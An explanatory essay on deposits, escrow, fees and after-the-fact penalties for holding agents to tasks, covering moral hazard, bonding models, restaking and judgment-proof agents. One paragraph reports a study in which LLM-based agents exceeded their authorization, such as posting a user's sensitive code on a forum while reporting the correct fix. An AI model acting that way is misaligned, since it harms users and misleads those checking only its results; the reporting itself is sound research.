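# Deposits or Charges Afterwards: How to Hold Agents to the Tasks They Accept

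## What can go wrong after an agent accepts a task, and what are the remedies?

When a car owner leaves a car with a mechanic, or a company gives a bookkeeper access to its accounts, a client is handing a task to an agent. The agent can be a person, a firm or a program. (Economists call the client the "principal", but in finance that word also means a sum of money.) After accepting a task, an agent can drop it or use the access it received for its own purposes.

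Contracts can hold an agent to its task in two broad ways. They can require a refundable deposit before the agent acts, which it loses if it misbehaves, or they can let the agent start with nothing at stake and charge it later, through a fee on every action or a penalty when somebody discovers a breach. In theory, a deposit and a penalty of the same size can give the agent the same incentive to behave. Their effects differ when the agent has spent or hidden its money by the time the client tries to collect, or when an honest agent can't afford the deposit.

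### Moral hazard

Economists call both problems moral hazard, because after the agreement the client can neither fully see nor fully control what the agent does, and the agent's interests differ from the client's. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, traces the phrase to fire insurance, which makes policyholders less careful and can even give them a reason to burn the building down. Arrow's own term is "hidden action", which he distinguishes from hidden information, where the agent knows something that the client does not, as when a buyer of life insurance knows better than the insurer how long he is likely to live.

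Hidden action becomes a problem when the client cannot observe what the agent does and the result depends partly on luck. If luck played no part, the client could infer what the agent did from the result. A landlord who takes a share of a tenant's harvest can see the harvest, but a poor one may be due to bad weather or to the tenant's idleness.

The parties' interests must also conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper to that year's economics prize, illustrates this with car insurance. Insurers could cover every loss in full if drivers took the same care whoever paid for the damage. If insurers could see every careless act, they could fully cover all losses except those caused by carelessness. Neither condition holds, so insurers use deductibles.

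Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that a contract penalizing the wrong action is enough when the client can observe the agent, but that something is lost even under the best contract when it cannot. In one of his examples, an agent repairs a machine, and the agent's effort determines how long the machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. The client sees only how long it did run. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best contract based on running time gets the client half the effort it would get if it could observe the repairs. Tying the repairman's pay more closely to running time would expose him to more risk, which he dislikes and would want to be compensated for.

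### Abandonment and misuse

Abandonment means accepting a task and not finishing it. The client usually finds out, because the work is missing. It loses time and has the trouble and expense of finding a replacement. In Holmstrom's terms this is close to the easy case, because a contract can name the bad action and attach a penalty to it. The open question is whether the penalty will hurt the agent.

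Misuse means that the agent uses the access or funds it received for the task in ways the client did not authorize. The client may never find out, and it can lose everything the agent has access to. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks by what the client must hand over before anyone can check the result. A client that orders a slide deck or a written report risks only the fee, but one that orders a currency exchange or a trade must release its own money first, and its possible loss has no fixed relation to the fee.

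Employee fraud gives some idea of the sums at stake. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 90% of them an employee stole or misused the employer's resources, with a median loss of $100,000. A typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss rose with rank, from $50,000 when an ordinary employee was responsible to $475,000 when an owner or executive was. Greater access probably explains only part of this difference, since senior people can also override the controls that would stop a clerk.

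All of these frauds were caught, so we cannot tell from them what share goes unnoticed, and ACFE concedes that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. This is a problem because every calculation of how large a deposit or penalty should be depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone notices a breach and proves it.

Neglected work is not always the cheaper failure. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) describes the case of the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, where staff slept in the control room. The plant was expected to stay closed for more than 20 months, while its owners spent about $14 million a month on replacement power. That comes to about $280 million over 20 months, while the staff gained only some sleep. A penalty based on the agent's gain can therefore be several orders of magnitude smaller than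 one based on the client's loss.

An agent can also commit misuse while successfully completing its task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested software agents built on large language models, checking both whether they completed the task and whether they did anything outside their authorization. In one scenario, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult an online forum. The agent posts sensitive code there under the user's account, then reports the correct fix. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, where access controls would block some of them. Still, a client who checks only the finished work will miss much of this misuse.

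### Four instruments

A **deposit** is the agent's own money, handed over before it acts. The agent gets it back after good conduct and forfeits some or all of it after a breach. A deposit is also called a bond, stake or collateral, and in blockchain systems forfeiture is called slashing. Dickens and colleagues observe that firms that rent out bicycles or cars rely on deposits partly because it is hard to shut out a customer who mistreated the goods last time.

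In **escrow**, a third party holds the client's payment for the job, releases it to the agent once the work passes inspection, and otherwise refunds the client. Neither side can withdraw the money alone. The person or body that inspects the work, called the evaluator, may also rule on whether an agent forfeits its deposit.

A **per-action fee** is a charge on each action, or on each task the agent accepts, regardless of how well the agent behaves.

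An **after-the-fact penalty** is due only if someone finds a breach. The client, or a court on its behalf, then collects it from the agent's reachable assets, meaning those it can take at that point. One example is liquidated damages, a sum the contract fixes in advance for a breach.

Two questions sort these instruments: when does the money leave the agent's control, and does the charge depend on what the agent does?

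| Instrument | Whose money | When it leaves the agent's control | Does the charge depend on conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Agent's | Before the agent acts | Yes |
| Escrow | Client's | The agent has no control of it until the work passes | Yes: no acceptable work, no payment |
| Per-action fee | Agent's | At each action or acceptance | No |
| After-the-fact penalty | Agent's | After someone finds a breach | Yes |

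Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, similarly classifies legal intervention by its timing and form. The state can fence off a reservoir before anyone pollutes it, fine a hotel for operating without sprinklers whether or not a fire breaks out, or make an injurer pay after harm has happened. The fence physically prevents the act, while the fine and the damages are sanctions, which work by threat. A deposit spans these categories, so timing alone does not describe it. The agent hands over the money before acting, but the deposit does not physically prevent a breach, and the agent loses the money only after one.

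A client can also protect itself by giving the agent less access. When the job can be done without the client's funds, withholding them may well be the cheapest protection, but often the job requires them. Hua and colleagues expect clients who see no limit to their possible loss to delegate only low-stakes tasks. A client without a good remedy therefore also loses the benefit of the work it never delegates, though this loss is less visible.

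"Upfront" and "conditional" are easy to confuse because the most familiar deposits are both. A tenant pays a holding deposit to take a flat off the market while the landlord checks references, and loses it if the application falls through. An entrance fee, which a new worker pays to get a job and never gets back, is upfront but unconditional. Like any non-refundable advance payment, it is not a deposit, even if it is called one. A penalty is conditional but not upfront, and a usage fee billed monthly is neither.

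The condition for returning a deposit also matters. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a software assistant that pays a holding deposit for its user and then tries to send the application documents to the letting agency's software. A permission check blocks the transfer, the application lapses and the user loses the money, although nobody misbehaved. The deposit depends on whether the application is completed, which is a cruder test than whether anyone behaved badly. In the bonding model of Dickens and colleagues, by contrast, a worker who misbehaves can keep the money, because one who shirks gets his bond back, along with his wage, unless the employer catches him.

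### A $100 job with access to $1,000

To see the differences in numbers, suppose a job pays the agent $100 on completion, costs the agent $60 to finish and gives it access to $1,000 of the client's money. The client always notices abandonment and detects misuse half the time, but never recovers stolen money, even when it identifies the thief. Suppose also that the agent cares only about money, values an even chance of $100 at $50, and does not expect to meet this client again. These figures are arbitrary, especially the 50% detection rate.

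If the client pays in advance, the agent does best to keep the $100 and abandon the task, since finishing would cost it $60. If the client promises to pay afterwards, the agent risks the client defaulting. Escrow addresses both problems without requiring the agent to put up any money. The agent can see that the payment exists, but gets none of it without doing the work. Finishing earns the agent $100 − $60 = $40 and abandoning earns it nothing, so it finishes.

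This holds until a better offer arrives. Suppose that on the first day, before the agent has spent anything, another client offers a job that would earn it $50 after costs and that it cannot combine with the present one. The agent leaves, and the evaluator returns the $100 to the client. Nobody compensates the client for the lost days or the search for a replacement, so the agent had no reason to take either into account. Once the agent has spent $30 of the $60, the same offer would no longer draw it away, because finishing costs only another $30 and still brings in $100, a gain of $70 compared with $50 from the other job. Escrow therefore gives the agent the least reason to stay at the start. The agent may also have reason to quit midway, if the work turns out to be so much harder than expected that the remaining cost exceeds $100.

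If the client charges a non-refundable $20 fee when the agent accepts, the agent ends up with $20 by finishing and $50 − $20 = $30 by leaving for the rival job. It still leaves, because the fee is gone either way and leaving brings $10 more, as before. Such a fee can influence whether the agent accepts the job, but not what it does next. If the $20 is instead a deposit, returned on completion, the agent gets $40 by finishing and $30 by leaving, so it stays. A $20 penalty for abandonment gives the same result, provided that the client can collect it.

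Escrow does much less to prevent theft of the $1,000. An honest agent earns $40. One that steals the money and does no work gains $1,000. One that steals the money but finishes the job as cover spends $60 and has an even chance of also collecting the $100 payment, for an average gain of $1,000 − $60 + $50 = $990. A thief risks losing only the payment in escrow, which is much too small to deter theft. For the payment alone to be enough, the client would have to offer at least $2,000 for work that costs $60.

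Hua and colleagues explain that the client is exposed before the evaluation, while escrow protects only what changes hands after it. They keep escrow for the fee and protect the funds by other means. A deposit of the agent's own money can provide that protection, but its size must then be based on the $1,000 and the odds of detection, and the price of the job is a poor guide to either.

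## How large must a deposit be to keep an agent honest?

A deposit deters a breach if the agent expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. The expected loss is the deposit times the chance of losing it, so a client can increase the expected loss by asking for a larger deposit or catching more breaches. A 50% chance of losing $2,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 both give an expected loss of $1,000.

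*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) used this equivalence to work out how much a state should spend on catching offenders. If offenders care only about the average, the state can hire fewer police and raise fines to match without increasing crime. It saves the most by pushing the chance of conviction close to zero and making the fine enormous. Fines suit this policy because society loses almost nothing when an offender's money passes to someone else, while a prison sentence harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money.

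The conclusion also holds for offenders who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than its average cost would. It fails for those who enjoy taking risks, who respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker thought American data on major felonies fitted this description. A client that relies on a huge deposit and rare checks is assuming that its employees and contractors are more cautious than such offenders, which may well be true.

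### The no-shirking condition

Becker and Stigler (1974) turned from fines to deposits in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, which studied police officers, auditors and other enforcers who might take bribes. Olken (2017) sets out a simple version of their model in *Corruption Lecture*. An official who takes a bribe keeps both the bribe and the salary if undetected, but if caught loses both and earns only what other employers would pay. To make honesty worthwhile, the government must pay a premium over that outside wage equal to the bribe times (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of detection. For a $1,000 bribe, the premium is $1,000 if p is 50% and $9,000 if p is 10%.

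Such premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler proposed charging each new official an entrance fee of the same amount. The official receives the income from this money while in the job and gets the money back after an honest career, so the fee works as a deposit.

Dickens and colleagues derive the deposit for an ordinary worker, who can either work or shirk. The worker hands over a deposit D at the start, and shirking saves effort worth 1. With probability p the firm catches a shirker, keeps the deposit and pays no wage, but the worker immediately finds another job at the outside wage r. A worker who does the job, or who shirks without the firm noticing, receives the wage w and gets D back. Working therefore brings w + D, while shirking brings 1 + (1 − p)(w + D) + pr on average. The worker has no reason to shirk if

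w + D ≥ 1 + (1 − p)(w + D) + pr.

Subtracting (1 − p)(w + D) from both sides leaves p(w + D) ≥ 1 + pr, and dividing by p gives

w + D ≥ 1/p + r.

If the firm pays exactly the outside wage, w and r cancel and the deposit must be at least 1/p. Losing the job then costs the worker nothing, so only the deposit deters shirking. With a 1 in 20 chance of detection, the deposit must be 20 times what the worker gains by shirking. *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?* (Dickens, Katz and Lang, 1986) gives the general version, in which a gain of v requires a deposit of v/p.

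If an agent would gain $1,000 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, v/p gives a deposit of $2,000, twice Becker and Stigler's figure. The formulas differ because a shirker who is caught has already enjoyed his rest, while a corrupt official who is caught must give up the bribe. The difference always equals the agent's gain, so a client that can recover whatever the agent took needs a deposit smaller by that amount.

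The probability p in these formulas is the chance of losing the deposit, which can be far lower than the chance of an inspection. In an experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell by only about 8 percentage points, to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular tendering, which are suspicious but don't prove theft. A client that inspects every job can set p at 100% only if its inspections produce evidence that the evaluator will accept.

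### A deposit for the $100 job

In the running example, the agent earns $40 after costs by finishing the job. Suppose a rival client offers it a job worth $70 after costs before it has started. The agent would gain $30 by leaving, so a $30 deposit is just enough to remove the temptation. Because the client always notices abandonment, we don't need to divide the $30 by a probability of detection.

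The client may not want to ask for a deposit much larger than its loss if the agent abandons the task. If abandonment costs the client $30 and the agent receives another offer worth $200, the agent can forfeit a $30 deposit, which covers the client's loss, and still be better off. A $500 deposit would keep the agent in the first job even though it would be better to leave.

Theft calls for a much larger sum. At 50% detection, the most tempting plan is to steal the client's $1,000 and finish the job as cover. The thief and the honest agent both spend $60 on the work, so that cost drops out of the comparison. The thief gains $1,000 and has an even chance of losing both the deposit and the $100 in escrow. To deter it, the client needs

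0.5 × ($100 + D) ≥ $1,000,

so D must be at least $1,900. That is 19 times the agent's pay and nearly twice the money it could steal. With certain detection the same calculation gives $900, but a thief that expected the client to catch it would not bother with the work. It would save the $60, which raises the necessary deposit to $960.

An honest agent gets all of this back, so its only cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. At 10% a year, locking up $1,900 for a week costs about $3.65, which the agent can easily afford out of its $40 surplus. The cost rises steeply as detection gets worse:

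| Chance of detecting theft | Deposit needed | Cost of locking it up for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $960 | $1.85 |
| 50% | $1,900 | $3.65 |
| 10% | $9,900 | $19.04 |
| 5% | $19,900 | $38.27 |
| 1% | $99,900 | $192.12 |

Just below 5%, the cost of the deposit uses up the whole surplus, so an honest agent turns the job down. The client could offer more pay, but it would then be paying for the deposit.

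A week may also be too short to hold the deposit, because the agent has nothing left to forfeit if the client returns it before discovering a theft. Holding $1,900 for 12 months, which is how long the typical fraud in ACFE's data stayed hidden, costs $190, nearly five times what the agent earns from the job. Deposits are therefore cheapest for tasks where misuse is discovered quickly.

### Why clients still pay for monitoring

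In the model of Dickens and colleagues, monitoring costs the firm money but a larger deposit costs nobody anything, so the firm can replace any deterrence from monitoring with a larger deposit. It therefore spends nothing on monitoring, pays the wage workers could earn elsewhere, and relies on the small chance that ordinary management will catch a shirker. Dickens and colleagues compare this to the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's advice to "hang tax evaders with probability zero".

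Actual firms, by contrast, spend substantial amounts on supervision and security. In 1983, about 7% of nonfarm private-sector workers in the United States were supervisors or inspectors. American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and a group of 168 large retailers spent 0.42% of sales on security and preventing losses. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division, or nearly $300 per employee.

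Some of this spending has other purposes, since supervisors also organize the work. Expense claims are clearer evidence. A firm that followed the model would check a few claims and punish false ones severely, but firms look at least briefly at every claim. Dickens and colleagues conclude that something must keep deposits below the size the model requires, and they mainly blame the courts' hostility to penalties and the damage to morale.

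The cost of locked capital is a further reason not to combine rare detection with a large deposit. Their model leaves this cost out by treating a larger deposit as free. In the running example, raising detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary deposit from $9,900 to $1,900, which saves about $15 a week in capital costs. If the inspection needed for this costs $10 per job, the client and the agent are better off with the inspection and the smaller deposit. Lowering detection towards zero, as Becker advised, therefore starts to raise the total cost well before detection reaches zero.

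The evaluator's mistakes make large deposits even more expensive. Suppose the evaluator wrongly finds theft in 1% of honest jobs. Honesty then protects the agent slightly less from losing the deposit, so the deposit has to rise to about $1,940. An honest agent also has a 1% chance of losing both the deposit and the $100 payment. That is an expected loss of about $20 per job, several times the cost of locking up the money. At an error rate of 2%, the expected loss is about $42, and an honest agent would refuse the work. Stigler (1974) similarly observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because people then gain less by obeying the law.

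Dickens and colleagues doubt that errors explain much of the monitoring they document. A firm that can identify even a few shirkers with certainty could confiscate only their deposits, and require larger deposits to make up for the shirkers it doesn't punish. In the running example, this may work if the client can prove 10% of thefts beyond doubt. The deposit rises to $9,900 and costs the agent $19 a week, compared with about $24 for the smaller deposit with a 1% error rate. But if the client can prove only 1% of thefts, the deposit costs the agent $192 a week, which makes the solution useless.

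Deposits can be large for software agents too. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes one configuration in which a single high-risk task requires a deposit of $324,000. Locking up that money costs about $89 a day, or roughly 10% a year, and an honest agent will accept the task only if the reward covers this cost. The proposal would let agents with little capital pool their money in a shared deposit. An agent that cheats would then bear only part of the loss, so it would have less incentive to behave than if it had put up the whole deposit itself.

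A deposit that is costly to hold can make cheating more attractive, because an honest agent bears that cost for as long as it stays in business, while a cheat who takes the money and leaves does not. In the model of markets for AI agents in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), increasing the deposit can add to the temptation once this cost exceeds a threshold. How close an agent is to the threshold depends on what it has posted and what else it could do with it.

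### Forfeiting part of a deposit

If every breach costs the agent its whole deposit, an agent that has committed a small breach has no reason to avoid a larger one. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. To preserve a reason not to commit the worse offence, which economists call marginal deterrence, the penalty must rise with the seriousness of the offence.

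Dickens and colleagues find it hard to see why this should matter to firms. They argue that a firm that can set deposits as high as it likes can deter all shirking from the outset, and that it could in any case confiscate a larger share of the deposit for a worse offence. The first argument does not account for agents that fail through bad luck.

Suppose the agent in the running example falls ill on the second day and cannot finish. If abandoning the task costs it the full $1,900 deposit, it can then take the client's $1,000 without losing anything more. If abandoning the task costs only $30, it still has most of its deposit to lose by taking the money.

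This gentler rule requires a slightly larger deposit. An agent that has dropped the job no longer has a $100 payment to lose, so the rest of its deposit must be enough on its own to deter theft. This means 0.5 × (D − $30) must be at least $1,000, so D must be at least $2,030. The extra $130 over the $1,900 deposit costs the agent 25 cents a week.

### One deposit for many tasks

An agent that takes one job after another can post a new deposit each time or leave a standing deposit with the client. If the jobs don't overlap and the client discovers any theft before the next one starts, the same $1,900 is enough either way, and a standing deposit avoids moving money back and forth. But if thefts stay hidden for months, one deposit has to cover many past jobs as well as the present one.

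The client can also build up a standing deposit by withholding pay. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) shows why this is a poor substitute for an upfront deposit. Suppose a worker could earn $2,000 a month elsewhere, gains $1,000 a month by shirking and has a 10% chance of being caught each month. He needs $10,000 at stake to deter him from shirking. Even if the firm withholds all his pay, the fund takes five months to reach that level, and until then he does better to shirk. With an upfront deposit of $10,000, he would have worked from the first day. An earlier, longer version, *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (Akerlof and Katz, 1986), adds that the firm should monitor new workers intensively and reduce monitoring as their funds grow.

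Simultaneous jobs are harder to cover. Ten copies of the $100 job would require $19,000 in separate deposits. If the agent instead pledges the same $1,900 to all ten clients, it can take $10,000 and lose only the deposit and the $400 it would have earned honestly.

A shared deposit can work if it is large enough, and it can be smaller than ten separate deposits combined. Stigler notes that someone who commits n offences, each with detection probability p, has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one conviction. For ten thefts at 50% each, that is 99.9%. An agent that stole from all ten clients would be almost sure to lose a deposit that any one of them could claim, so it might as well skip the work. It would then compare the $10,000 from stealing with the $400 surplus and the deposit it would keep by being honest, so a $9,600 deposit would be enough to deter it. That is about half the total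 of ten separate deposits, but it depends on the clients detecting theft independently. If they all rely on the same faulty check, the thief may well escape detection by all of them.

Blockchain networks have tried shared deposits on a large scale. The operators who process transactions, called validators, put up deposits, and "restaking" lets them pledge the same deposit to several services. These arrangements hold more than $20 billion, according to *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025). A validator that attacks several services can gain from each attack, but it can't lose more than its one deposit.

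Services can be unsafe even when each has more money deposited behind it than an attacker could take from it. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give an example with three services, each of which an attacker could rob of one unit. Three validators have deposited one unit each, and each guards two services, so every service has two units behind it. If one validator drops out, the other two guard all three services between them, so they can take three units and lose only their two deposits.

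The network is safe only if no group of validators could profit from attacking any set of services it is able to attack. This is very hard to check in a large network because there are so many combinations of validators and services. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that if attacks always cost at least 10% more than they bring in, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all deposits can't lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) adds that limiting the overlap between services' deposits bounds the profit from attacking them together.

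Sharing also exposes each service to the others' mistakes. If one service confiscates a deposit through a software error, the others lose their protection too. Bar-Zur and Eyal suggest letting validators pledge a portion of their deposit to each service, even if the portions add up to more than the whole. When a validator forfeits one portion, the remaining deposit still backs its other pledges. In many of the networks they analyzed, this was more robust than pledging the entire deposit to every service.

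All these calculations assume that the client knows which deposits belong to the same agent. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who has 200 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and needs 100 for an attack. The attacker registers under two names with 100 each and attacks under one, so the other 100 cannot be seized. A client that requires a separate deposit for each task, sized to what that task puts at risk, does not need to know what else the agent owns or under which name.

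## Do penalties after the fact work on agents with little to lose?

A $1,900 penalty deters theft as well as a $1,900 deposit if the agent can pay it, the client can find the agent, and the evaluator would reach the same verdict either way. In the running example, a 50% chance of losing both the $1,900 and the $100 payment is just enough to cancel the gain from theft, whether the agent hands over the $1,900 before the job or after the verdict. Under these conditions the penalty is better, because an honest agent doesn't have to lock up its money.

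A client can raise the penalty to allow for agents that are hard to find, just as it can for breaches that are hard to detect. If one thief in five disappears after the client discovers the theft, the client can raise the penalty to $2,375, since 80% of $2,375 is $1,900.

No such adjustment works on an agent that can't pay the penalty. Suppose the client can recover at most $300 from the agent and detects theft half the time. An agent caught stealing loses the $300 and its $100 payment, so theft costs it $200 on average and brings in $1,000. Raising the penalty to $100,000 changes nothing, because the client still can't collect more than $300. Better detection doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the client caught every thief, the agent could take the $1,000, skip the work, lose its $300 and come out $700 ahead, compared with $40 for honest work. With 50% detection, the client can safely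 give this agent access to no more than $200.

This agent cannot raise a $1,900 deposit, so requiring one keeps it from taking the task. The penalty lets it take the task but doesn't deter it from stealing. The deposit is clearly safer for the client, but it also excludes an agent with $300 that would never have stolen anything, which then loses the $40 it would have earned.

### The judgment-proof problem

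Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability as a risk of losing $30,000. Such a person therefore takes too little care and may also take up activities whose risks outweigh their benefits. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it cannot lose more than the $100 million.

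The simplest version of the mathematics is in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A person can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing a harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a person with assets y cannot pay more than y, so he minimizes

x + p(x) min(y, h),

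where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. If his assets at least equal the harm, the two expressions are the same and he takes the right amount of care. If they are smaller, each dollar he spends on care saves him less than it saves society, so he stops spending too early. The poorer he is, the earlier he stops.

Shavell gives an example with a possible harm of 100, which we can read as dollars. A precaution costing $2.49 reduces the probability of harm from 15% to 10%. This lowers the expected harm by $5, so the precaution is worth taking. Someone with $50 of assets can lose at most $50, so the precaution lowers his expected liability by $2.50. He takes it, because that is one cent more than it costs. Someone with $20 doesn't take it, because it lowers his expected liability by only $1.

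In this model the injurer is always held liable for the harm. When some breaches go undetected, as in the running example, assets equal to the harm are not enough for penalties to work.

The problem is less severe if the agent pays only when it was careless, because taking the precaution then removes its liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. The precaution now saves the person with $20 an expected $3 (15% of $20), which is more than the $2.49 it costs. A client that can judge how the agent worked can therefore deter carelessness in somewhat poorer agents than a client that sees only the result. But anyone with less than $16.60 would still skip the precaution.

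*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2005) shows that the effect of low assets on precautions also depends on whether the injurer can reduce the probability of an accident, the size of the harm, or both. An agent with $300, for example, has no financial reason to spend anything on reducing a possible loss from $1,000 to $500, because it would lose its $300 either way.

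### Requiring agents to own assets

One remedy is a minimum asset requirement, which lets people take part in a risky activity only if they own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell considers a state that can observe people's assets, but not how much care they take or how much they gain from the activity. The requirement keeps out the poorest, who would take the least care and have the least reason to ask whether the activity is worth the risk. It does not make the people who remain more careful.

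A minimum asset requirement also excludes some people who should take part because they would gain more than the expected harm, even though they would be careless. In the earlier paper's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is only about $100,000. If the state requires assets of $2 million, it excludes firms that would gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate. Shavell therefore calls the requirement "undiscriminating".

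The best minimum in the model is always below the full harm. Suppose the state lowers the minimum from the full harm by a dollar. The people this lets in can pay for all but a dollar of the harm they might cause, so nearly all of them make the right decision about whether to take part. The few who should have stayed out are borderline cases, so they cause almost no net loss, while the others gain a good deal from taking part. The best minimum may even be zero, if people gain more from the activity on average than the expected harm when nobody takes any care.

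This argument does not carry over directly to theft. It relies on behavior getting gradually worse as assets fall, but the agent in the running example is honest with $1,900 at stake and steals the whole $1,000 with slightly less. A client that sets the deposit at $1,500 to attract more applicants does not deter agents like this one. A smaller deposit makes sense only if agents differ in their scruples or in how easily they could use the stolen money, so that $1,500 is enough to deter most of them.

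Shavell treats assets as fixed, but adds that people can save and firms can raise capital. The requirement should then be higher, because fewer people remain shut out. But firms can also keep little money where a court could reach it. Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001) cites an estimate by Ringleb and Wiggins that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. Much else changed in those 13 years, but dividing a business into small companies is an obvious response to penalties that cannot exceed a company's assets.

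### Owning money is different from locking it up

Shavell's requirement is milder than a deposit. The agent has to own the money but can keep using it, so a wealthy agent can comply at almost no cost. In the running example, the client could check that an applicant has $1,900 in the bank and then rely on a penalty. This would spare the agent the cost of a deposit, but the $1,900 may be gone by the time the client discovers a theft, since an agent planning to steal would presumably move it first.

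American environmental regulators have used both methods. Operators of landfills, mines and oil facilities must show in advance that they can pay for cleanup. They can buy a guarantee or set money aside, and most programs also let a firm qualify by passing a test of its finances. Boyd objects mainly that such tests give the regulator no claim to any particular asset, so it has to compete with other creditors if the firm fails.

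A firm's finances can also collapse faster than a regulator can react. The chemical company Dow Corning went from an AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants, and could no longer act as its own guarantor for its hazardous waste site in Michigan. It then needed an outside guarantee just when guarantors were least willing to provide one. The federal rules that Boyd describes gave a firm until 90 days after the end of its financial year to report that it had failed the test, and another 120 days to find a replacement.

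Coal mining provides more recent cases. Under "self-bonding", a company backs its promise to restore mined land with its own balance sheet. Malone and Winslow (2018), in *Financial Assurance*, conclude from the bankruptcies of Peabody, Alpha and Arch that this no longer works.

These cases are all failures, so they don't show how many firms passed the test and later paid. The tests do have some predictive value. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that firms with less than $10 million in tangible net worth went bankrupt four times as often as firms with more. But the agency also found that 37 of the 40 medium-sized waste companies it looked at had closing and cleanup obligations larger than their net worth. A regulator that checks one site at a time can easily count the same assets more than once, much as several clients can rely on one shared deposit.

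Boyd describes cash accounts and certificates of deposit as "particularly iron-clad" if an independent institution holds them and the regulator is the sole beneficiary. Such a deposit costs an honest agent more than a test of its wealth would, but the money cannot disappear before a breach, as it can after such a test.

### Compulsory insurance

An agent that cannot afford a deposit may be able to pay someone else to cover its liability. Shavell considers a person with assets of $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but his expected liability is $1,000. If the state makes him buy $500,000 of liability insurance, he pays a premium of $5,000 before he starts, so he has to consider whether the activity is worth at least that much to him.

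The state has to make this insurance compulsory because it is a bad bargain for anyone with few assets. In the 1986 paper's example, someone with $30,000 considers buying cover for a $100,000 liability. About 70% of the premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay himself.

Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their care and set the premium accordingly. Without insurance, the person with $100,000 reduces his expected loss by $100 if he lowers the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer that observes his care, the same improvement lowers his premium by $500.

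If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance tends to reduce it instead. Someone with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 and has $80,000 of cover stands to lose only $20,000, so he takes less care. The effect is less familiar when the possible liability is $1,000,000. He would lose everything in an accident even with $500,000 of cover, but paying a $30,000 premium leaves him only $170,000 to lose, so he has slightly less reason to be careful. Shavell finds that people take no care at all if the insurance covers the whole liability and the insurer cannot observe their care.

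Even then, insurance can improve decisions about whether to take part. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of $100 however careful people are. A third of people would gain $15 from it and should go ahead, while the rest would gain $5 and should not. A minimum asset requirement has to be $50 to deter the second group, since anyone poorer has an expected liability below $5, but it also excludes everyone in the first group who has less than $50. Compulsory insurance costs $10, which deters the second group and admits anyone in the first who can pay the premium. Insurance is therefore the better rule when the main problem is that the wrong people take part, though an asset requirement can be better when it is carelessness that insurers cannot see.

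Deliberate theft, the danger in the running example, is particularly hard to insure. Suppose an underwriter guarantees the client's $1,000 for the agent with $300 of assets, but cannot watch what the agent does. Stealing still pays the agent best. Since the client detects half of all thefts, the underwriter expects to pay out $500 and recover at most $150 from the agent on average, so it would have to charge $350 for a job on which an honest agent earns $40. If only one agent in twenty were a thief, the premium would fall to $17.50, which honest agents could afford. The client would get its money back when it discovered a theft, but the thieves would still steal.

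An underwriter can do better if it knows more than the client or can control the agent more closely. It has a commercial reason to examine the agent's record, for example, or to insist on approving large transfers. Boyd counts this scrutiny among the main advantages of having polluters buy guarantees from private firms. He also notes that an insurer usually pays claims even if its customer could have paid them, whereas the issuer of a surety bond pays only if the customer cannot or does not. The issuer can then demand the money back from the customer. An agent with assets therefore still stands to lose them, and the bond costs less than insurance because the issuer mainly takes on the risk that the agent can't pay.

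When the breach harms outsiders, the state can also make the client pay. Pommey (2020), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models a client that hires an agent to prevent accidents and dictates the terms of the contract. If the agent may be unable to pay, the regulator should fine only the client, because any part of the fine that falls on the agent may go unpaid, which weakens their joint incentive to prevent the accident. Fining the client doesn't help when the client is itself the victim, because it already bears the loss.

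### Why the poorest bidder can win

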